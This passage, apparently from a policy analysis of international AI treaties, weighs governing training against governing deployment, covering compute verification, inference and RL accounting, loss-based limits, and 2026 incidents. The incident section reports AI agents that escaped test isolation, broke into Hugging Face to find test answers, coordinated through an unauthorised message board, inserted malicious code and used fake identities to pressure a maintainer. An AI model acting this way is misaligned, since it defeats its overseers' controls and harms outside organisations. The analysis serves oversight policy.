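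Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner, since technicians can add them to existing data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that some might take only months of focused work, though it adds that nobody yet knows what a large-scale network of them would cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors apply to their seals, under which the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that someone can find later.

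Confidential checking already works on a small scale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack, who led the work on *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks this technology is probably good enough for commercial models. It probably isn't good enough for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A treaty between those two countries would need something stronger, whether it covered training or deployment.

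### Scale and stage

Most of the advantage that supporters claim for training turns out to be an advantage of size. The same methods reveal a large training run and a large deployment, and both escape notice when they are small. Adjusting a model after pretraining is a good example of small training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as inference, because the computer must also work out how to change each weight. To train the earlier model of 100 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens would take

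6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

Six chips could change a model in this way in about seven hours, if they had enough memory. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls such changes nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of a model have spread.

| | Training | Deployment | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | A run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days | A service for a billion people | Satellites, company accounts, chip registers |
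| A thousand chips | A run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days | A service for about 17 million people | Chip registers, whistleblowers |
| A few chips | Adjusting an existing model | A service for 100,000 people | Very little |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) applies the idea of verification to both training and deployment, including the size and speed of the compute each uses.

One remaining difference is that training a frontier model has a minimum size, while using one does not. Inspectors who could see every training run above that minimum would know about every new frontier model, but if they could see only every large deployment, they would miss a stolen or open model running on a few chips. Baker and colleagues accept this gap so that small computers can be left alone. They think the first two of their layers might also detect small uses of a frontier model, provided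 its developer had never let the weights leave monitored chips.

Training being easier to observe is a good reason to begin with it, but not to ignore large deployments, since inspectors would already be watching the chips that run them. The minimum size of a dangerous training run is also falling, so the difference in how easily the two stages can be observed will shrink unless progress in training methods slows.

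Some deployment decisions are easy to observe without monitoring compute. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can see it, so a treaty partner could check compliance with a ban on publication by looking online. Secretly passing the weights to an ally would be much harder to detect.

Among large deployments, internal use is the hardest to observe. Baker and colleagues note that testing a company's public products would reveal nothing about a model that the company keeps for its own research, or that a government uses for cyberattacks. Inspectors might learn from a complete register that a company had 50,000 chips running day and night, but they would still have to find out whether the company was using them to serve customers, do AI research or train its next model.

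## Whether training and deployment can be told apart

Inspectors who knew exactly what 50,000 chips were computing might still be unable to tell whether the work was training or deployment. Developers run a model to generate its own training data and to help develop its successor, and they also make it more capable without retraining it. An agreement that covers only training has to specify whether each of these activities falls under the treaty or national law.

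### Running a model in order to train it

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, while inference leaves them fixed. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and adjusting the weights. The developer runs the model many times on each problem, grades the attempts, uses them to adjust the weights, then copies the new weights to the chips that generate attempts and starts again.

Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and so is grading them if the grader is another model. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token of inference and 6 for training, a developer that learned once from every attempt would spend a quarter of its compute on generating them:

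2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25%

If it generated ten attempts for each one it learned from, the share would be

(10 × 2) ÷ (10 × 2 + 6) ≈ 77%

Most of the computation in such a training run would be the same kind that serves customers.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes further ways to use inference for training. A reasoning model can write huge numbers of proofs and programs, and the developer can add the correct ones to the next model's pretraining data. A model can also grade existing documents so that the developer can drop the poor ones.

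The most ambitious method repeats a cycle of amplification and distillation, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times before selecting one. The combination played much better than the network alone (amplification). DeepMind then trained the network to predict the combination's moves (distillation) and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 4.9 million games, the network played at roughly the level of a human professional even without the search.

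Very little of that computation changed any weights. If the search consulted the network 1,000 times for each move, and DeepMind trained on each position once, the share would be

6 ÷ (1,000 × 2 + 6) ≈ 0.3%

Ord doesn't know whether the cycle would take language models nearly as far, since it might stall early or need ever larger models. But ordinary reinforcement learning already makes it hard to treat inference as something that happens only after training.

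### Gains that leave the weights alone

A finished model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, distinguish three sources of such gains. One is more inference, usually longer reasoning or many attempts at the same problem. One such technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

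Another source is the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Such systems cost little compared with pretraining, and once someone works out how to build one, the method spreads freely.

The third source is access to restricted assets, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They find these gains hard to estimate because developers and outside testers don't have the assets. A training inspector wouldn't have them either, and so would face the same difficulty.

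Ord offers a rough exchange rate for extra inference. Ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. Counting in factors of ten, this suggests the rule of thumb

effective increase = increase in pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model that used 100 times as much inference, or two factors of ten, would then perform as if its developer had pretrained it with about 25 times as much compute:

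10^(0.7 × 2) ≈ 25

The rule is only an average. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. If every answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. This limit favours a training-only regime, because anyone who wants these gains on a large scale, including somebody who steals a model or downloads an open one, needs a large data centre, which inspectors could find. The exception is a user with a few important tasks, who could use enormous amounts of inference on each without needing many chips.

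Governments have mostly ignored inference. Ansari found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's order, and the comparable benchmarks in the UK's emerging code of practice, apply only to training.

Future models may also keep learning while people use them. Goemans and colleagues explain that today's models are largely static because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. If researchers overcame this, every deployed copy would still be in training and could gradually lose the safety training it had when inspectors approved it.

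### What pretraining loss leaves out

One way to see how much of a model's ability comes after pretraining is to measure the pretrained model separately. The usual measure is loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a piece of text it had never seen:

loss = − average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower values are better for both measures.

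In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to set shared limits on AI development. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If those losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. One clear advantage of basing a treaty on loss rather than FLOP is that loss measures what pretraining achieved, so it reflects better data and methods as well as more chips.

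Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), set OpenAI's loss beside Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
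|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which fits SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. The 15.5-point gap between their scores must come from something other than better pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

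Anthropic adapted its index from a public one by Epoch AI that combines many tests into a single score. An unofficial set of notes, *Epoch AI*, explains that Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal tests, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. However, Epoch AI's own index shows a similar shift. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

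Kaplan also objects that developers could change their loss by altering how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous route. A treaty that covered only pretraining would create the same incentive, whether it limited FLOP or loss. Pachocki's proposal, however, would combine loss with other measurements.

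Pretraining still matters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same data to mean that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The stage that contributes most has changed at least once in three years, so a treaty written around one stage could soon be out of date.

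Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue if pretraining stood still. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each one's score on Epoch AI's index from two things: the perplexity of the pretrained model underneath and the release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so the ratio was

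6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could roughly halve the speed of progress. If pretraining were capped, developers would have more reason to invest in everything else, so progress might be faster than his figure suggests. They might also find ways to raise perplexity artificially. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be very capable.

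The 52% also covers several kinds of improvement. Better reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a treaty could count it as training, but longer reasoning leaves the weights unchanged. Ivanov's estimate is therefore strong evidence against a treaty limited to pretraining, but weaker evidence against one that also covers post-training.

### How one developer divides its compute

Companies don't divide their chips neatly between training models and serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, which would normally include both experiments and training runs. Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

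Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track this division, along with how much of AI research AI itself performs. For the week of 13 to 20 July, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and safety work about 6%. If research and development took two-thirds of the total, AI-driven research would account for

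0.67 × 0.12 ≈ 8%

of everything Anthropic computed. At the rate at which the company spent money in the first half of the year, that would be about $700 million every six months. The estimate is rough, because the two figures cover different periods, but it suggests that a company's use of its own models for research is already a very large activity.

An AI agent's work on a research problem is also hard to classify, because the agent uses inference to think and may start training runs to test its ideas. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* repeats figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* showing that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and that a typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic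 in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Whatever the size of the effect, a model that inspectors approved as a finished product could help create the next one before any customer has used the approved model.

### Four definitions of training

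Four definitions could extend a treaty on training to later improvements. To compare them, suppose that a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors have approved a model with 200 billion active parameters and pretraining on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer then improves the model in several ways. It has the model generate 100 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and adjusts the weights using the best 10 trillion:

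generating attempts: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^14 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP

adjusting weights: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Next, it lets the model reason a hundred times longer on hard tasks and connects it to new tools. Finally, it sets thousands of copies to work designing a successor.

| Definition of training | What counts after approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All compute that changes weights | Adjusting weights | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, within the cap |
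| That compute plus the compute that generates training data | Adjusting weights and generating attempts | 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP in total, above the cap |
| A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training | Adjusting weights | 120 times the limit |
| Internal use for AI research counts as development | Copies working on the successor | The developer needs approval for the research |

Counting all compute that changes weights is the simplest approach and would improve on counting only pretraining. But it gives developers an incentive to shift compute from updating the weights to generating attempts for the model to learn from. With a method like AlphaGo Zero's, the counted compute could be well under 1% of the total.

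Counting the compute used to generate training data removes that reward, provided that the count includes attempts the developer throws away. Otherwise, a company could generate a thousand answers and report only the compute for the one it kept. But under this definition, the same computation can be deployment when it happens and training later. If a company answers a customer's question in March and trains on the conversation in June, its March inference becomes part of a training run. The developer might also buy the data from a company in another country. Inspectors would need a record of where all the generated data came from, and the treaty would need a rule for data with no record. The safest rule would assume that undocumented data took the most compute that is plausible.

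A separate post-training limit like MIRI's is much stricter. (MIRI's full draft would have banned this model at the start, but another treaty could borrow the limit.) With 10^23 FLOP, the developer could adjust the weights on only about 83 billion tokens, less than 1% of what it used:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.3 × 10^10 tokens

A limit on later training works for models whose original training nobody can undo, including open ones. It also prevents a developer from keeping pretraining small to leave room for a large amount of reinforcement learning. The limit would have to apply to the total of a model's later training, or the developer could split the work into many small runs. However, some harmful changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, need far less than 10^23 FLOP.

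Ord mentions a related option: keep the high threshold for most models but set a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for those whose post-training prepares them to use large amounts of inference. The hypothetical model would then need a new review after its reinforcement learning, whatever its total compute. Ord notes that this makes the rule more complex and leaves fewer clear boundaries.

No definition that counts only these kinds of computation covers longer reasoning, new tools or the copies that work on a successor. The fourth definition brings in the last of these. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider which uses of compute a rule should restrict if it aims to slow AI progress. They set three tests for a definition:

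- Restricting the activities it covers should slow progress substantially.
- It should still work when companies relabel their activities to avoid it.
- Experts should largely agree on what it covers.

Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield prefer something narrower, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and outsiders can still use the models. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would largely ignore activities that need little compute.

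Such a rule would cover the thousands of copies of the hypothetical model that are designing a successor, but not an engineer who uses a coding assistant for an hour. The developer could evade it by letting a friendly startup do the same research as a paying customer. To close that loophole, the treaty would have to cover AI research by large customers too, and the international body would then be regulating how people use the model.

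Whether a law covers a developer's internal use of its models can depend on the wording. In early 2025, Ord wrote that the EU's threshold required oversight only once a company deployed a model, and only inside the EU, so developers could make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Ansari cites a later analysis that found the AI Act applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the duties mean for inference. Treaty negotiators could avoid this dispute by naming internal research in the text.

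The second and fourth definitions together would cover most of what a developer does to improve its own models, and a treaty could add a post-training limit for models whose weights are already public. This would still leave most uses to national law, but a government that accepted the fourth definition would give up control over one kind of deployment, even if the treaty called it development.

Longer reasoning and new tools for customers would remain outside the agreement. Inspectors could allow for them when approving a model by testing it with generous amounts of inference and good software. Goemans and colleagues suggest estimating what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than its absolute limit. In this example, inspectors would test the model at a hundred times its normal reasoning length before the developer offered that option. They couldn't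 anticipate every future tool, so the approval would need to expire or require retesting after important discoveries.

### What inspectors would need to see

MIRI's draft relies on inspectors being able to tell training from deployment. Scher and colleagues write that chip monitoring starts with finding out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The simplest evidence is physical, such as a data centre's pattern of power use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise the work, but temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like on those particular machines.

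A more promising method is to make chips physically unsuitable for large training runs. The same study describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text a model produces, but training across many groups requires them to exchange corrections to the weights, which are much larger.

The hypothetical model shows the difference. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could generate at most about 128,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes each, that is only half a megabyte:

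128 × (4 × 10^14) ÷ (4 × 10^11) × 4 bytes ≈ 5 × 10^5 bytes per second

If all 200 billion parameters are active, one full set of corrections at 2 bytes each comes to 400 gigabytes. Through a connection just fast enough for the text, a single exchange would take about nine days:

(4 × 10^11) ÷ (5.1 × 10^5) ≈ 7.8 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 9 days

Ordinary training needs many thousands of such exchanges. Methods that exchange corrections less often or compress them would narrow the gap between training and deployment, so regulators might have to tighten the limit over time.

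Slow connections would do less to prevent post-training. One group of 128 chips could use up MIRI's entire allowance of 10^23 FLOP in about 23 days without sending anything outside:

10^23 ÷ (128 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

They also wouldn't stop a developer from generating training data. About 30,000 chips arranged in these groups could produce all 100 trillion tokens of attempts in 39 days, and the text could leave through the same connections that carry answers to customers. Reinforcement learning would suffer somewhat because each new version of the weights would take nine days to arrive, but a developer that generated its data in one large batch wouldn't have this problem.

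To tell training from deployment, inspectors would have to know where a model's output goes as well as what the chips are doing. They could compare fingerprints of the weights over time to confirm that the chips kept running the approved model. To rule out hidden data generation, they would also need evidence that the requests came from real customers and that the answers didn't end up in another cluster's training data, though a state determined to cheat could supply false customers.

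The alternative is to account for all the chips' time. In the approach that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, an operator keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check part of it and then ask whether the unexplained time is long enough for a violation. The standard of proof would have to be high. The hypothetical post-training programme, including the attempts, takes 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or

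5.2 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 3.6 × 10^7 chip-hours

A company with 100,000 H100s has 8.8 × 10^8 chip-hours in a year. It could fit the whole prohibited programme into about 4% of them, so inspectors who had verified 95% of its work still could not rule out a violation. They could rule out a new pretraining run that needed a quarter of the year's chip-hours.

Secure processors attached to AI chips could make the register more reliable by comparing a chip's memory with the work the operator had declared. The study estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. It also recommended early work on chips that can only run models. Using such chips would rule out training on them, but would not show whether a developer was using their output to train a model elsewhere.

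Inspectors would have the most trouble with internal research, because the weights may not change and the output never leaves the company. They would have to see what tasks the developer gave its models, which means seeing its research plans. Anthropic intends to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's assessment shows that outsiders can study internal use this way, but may be able to pass on little of what they learn. A rival government would want to see the evidence that METR found most informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

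## How much of the risk a training-only regime would miss

Critics of a training-only regime say that most of the harm AI has done so far came from people using finished models. The record of 2026 supports them on crime and propaganda, but less so on the year's most alarming incidents, in which models acted against outside organisations while a developer or a government was testing them. Neither a limit on pretraining nor a rule about public release would clearly have applied to those incidents.

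### Crime and propaganda with released models

Hacking is the strongest example for the critics. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Security specialists test defences with software that lets AI agents carry out mock attacks, and the attackers had used this software on real targets. They ran it with cheap open models, or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

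The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* therefore advises the organisations under attack. A duty to report large training runs would not have helped them. A strict cap could have prevented the newest models from being built, but it couldn't have recalled the open models that criminals already had.

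Training controls are even less relevant to propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. In the Russian one, operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. In the Iranian one, the operators invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI closed the accounts.

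An ability to write convincing articles would not have given an inspector of the training run a reason to object to a model. It is also hard to say how much of the harm AI caused. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the Russian centre published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

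### Incidents during testing and internal use

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

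The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. It adds that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on alert people rather than on any technical barrier. Faulty instructions explain part of the behaviour, because in some runs they led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

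*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four similar cases that Anthropic found in its own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests had been set up wrongly and the connection was real.

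A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

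The most serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards, inside a system meant to isolate them from the internet. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models got out of that system and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated.

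A law on the release of AI products would not have covered that prototype, but close supervision of its training might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning that began in May. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and the store became a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two weeks later an agent found a way onto the internet. Unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype. The training rewarded some of that probing.

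One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. The agents obtained their first Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, 59 days after the first note. Inspectors who could read the training logs and order a pause would have had eight weeks to act.

Inspectors who counted only FLOP would have had no warning. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so a compute threshold that allowed one would probably have allowed the other.

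The evidence about May and June comes mainly from OpenAI itself. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. The independent account therefore covers the attack better than the training that preceded it.

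As part of their responses, OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs and Anthropic suspended some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pausing a run is therefore a practical response to bad behaviour, though in these cases the companies themselves decided when to pause and resume.

The table sorts the cases by the control that could have stopped them.

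| Control | Cases | Whether a treaty on training would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known weaknesses, closing down resellers, limiting the publication of weights | AI-assisted hacking | No |
| Detecting abuse of a service and closing accounts | Influence campaigns | No |
| Isolating models during tests and monitoring them live | AISI's test, Anthropic's four break-ins, Hugging Face | Only if the treaty covered testing |
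| Restricting what a developer's own agents may do | Some of Anthropic's milder cases | Only if the treaty covered internal use |
| Examining behaviour during training, with power to pause | Hugging Face, and possibly the other test cases | Yes, if inspectors saw more than FLOP totals |

Isolating models during tests would have stopped the most serious cases, and it takes less effort than a treaty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now requires hacking tests to run without internet access by default, and someone must confirm this before each test. AISI is adding live monitoring and stricter control of internet access. But isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had cut off direct internet access and the models found a way through.

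A ban as strict as MIRI's would have prevented nearly all these incidents because the closed models involved would not have existed. It would also have prevented all the useful things people did with those models.

### What the counts leave out

These cases were chosen by newspapers, companies and one government institute, so they can't show where most harm arises.

Larger collections have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both rely largely on news reports, so they mostly record what journalists notice. A faked video of a politician is likely to be included, but a fraudulent email that a model helped to write probably isn't, because the victim can't tell that a model was involved. They also don't record how often people used AI without trouble, so a rising count could mean that AI has become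 more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more reporters write about it.

The public learns about incidents inside a company only if the company looks for them and publishes what it finds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth because it had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no other incidents as severe. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

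Even in a complete log, the number of incidents would depend on what its keepers counted as one. They could count AISI's test as one incident, or count its 10 runs or 19 actions separately. METR found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A database might record all of this as one entry, just as it would a single faked photograph.

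Rates vary just as widely with the setting. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 in AISI's test included an unauthorised action:

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%

Anthropic's wider search found four serious cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. AISI had set a very hard task with internet access and no filters. Most of Anthropic's transcripts came from other kinds of work, and many of the models had no internet access. Neither rate predicts what a model will do for an ordinary customer.

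Legal definitions could keep incidents that happen during testing off the record. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the government order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. Its sponsors named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, developers would have to report only certain severe events, and only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a test, so the duty to report might not have covered it.

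OpenAI favours a broader rule. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs supports a duty to warn any organisation whose security a model bypasses without permission during development or testing, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. These warnings would create a record of the cases that matter most to a training treaty.

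Counts also lag behind events. In early November the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials could then point to a surge in the flaws software companies were finding, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September, though the record in October would have shown little sign of the problem.

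Despite these faults, the critics are probably right that most individual harms come from released models, since around a billion people use them and only a few thousand work inside the companies that build them. But a government can't decide which risks deserve a treaty from frequency alone.

### Frequency and expected loss

The usual way to compare common small harms with rare large ones is expected loss, the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that AI causes 10,000 incidents a year, at an average cost of $1 million:

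10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion a year

Suppose also that each year brings a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion, or roughly two-fifths of what the world produces in a year:

0.001 × $50 trillion = $50 billion a year

In this example the catastrophe accounts for five-sixths of the expected loss. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000, an incident database would contain 10,000 ordinary incidents and no catastrophe, and everyone who read it would conclude that all the harm came from ordinary incidents. The two kinds of loss are equal when the yearly chance of catastrophe is

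$10 billion ÷ $50 trillion = 0.02%

The catastrophe matters more than the ordinary incidents only if its yearly chance is above that level. The break-even chance depends on the size of the catastrophe. One that cost $500 billion would need a yearly chance of 2% to match the ordinary losses.

The same numbers can show how much a training-only regime would miss. Suppose that it halved the chance of catastrophe and did nothing about ordinary incidents. The share of the total expected loss that remained would be

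1 − (0.5 × expected loss from catastrophe) ÷ (total expected loss)

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total expected loss | Share the regime would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion | 98% |
| 0.02% | $10 billion | $20 billion | 75% |
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $60 billion | 58% |
| 1% | $500 billion | $510 billion | 51% |

A regime that missed 58% of the risk could still be well worth its cost. In the third row it would save $25 billion a year on average, two and a half times the cost of all the ordinary incidents. The critics' argument shows that governments also need other measures, but it is a reason to reject the treaty only if the treaty would interfere with those measures or cost more than it saved.

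Expected loss treats one loss of $50 trillion as no worse than 50 million losses of $1 million, although a society can recover from the small losses and might not recover from the large one. Calculating it also requires putting a dollar value on deaths and on damage to elections, and people disagree about those values. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows.

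### What past harm says about catastrophe

The past is a poor guide to that chance. People have used chatbots on a large scale for about four years without a catastrophe of this size. If the chance had been 0.1% in each of those years, the probability of getting through all four would have been

0.999^4 ≈ 99.6%

If the chance had been zero, it would have been 100%. Four quiet years are almost equally likely in either case, so they give hardly any reason to prefer one figure to the other. By the usual statistical standard of 95% confidence, they rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%:

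1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Ruling out a 0.1% chance in the same way would take about 3,000 quiet years. This assumes the chance stays constant, but models in 2026 can do things that models in 2023 could not.

None of this means the chance is large. The same four years are just as consistent with a chance of one in a billion, and an argument that works equally well whatever the true figure can't help anyone estimate it. Someone who proposes 0.1% needs other evidence.

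OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Together with the summer's incidents, this makes it more plausible that a model could do enormous damage without anyone intending it.

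Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, develops the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he argues that this was because the agents had limited abilities, and that a more capable group behaving just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

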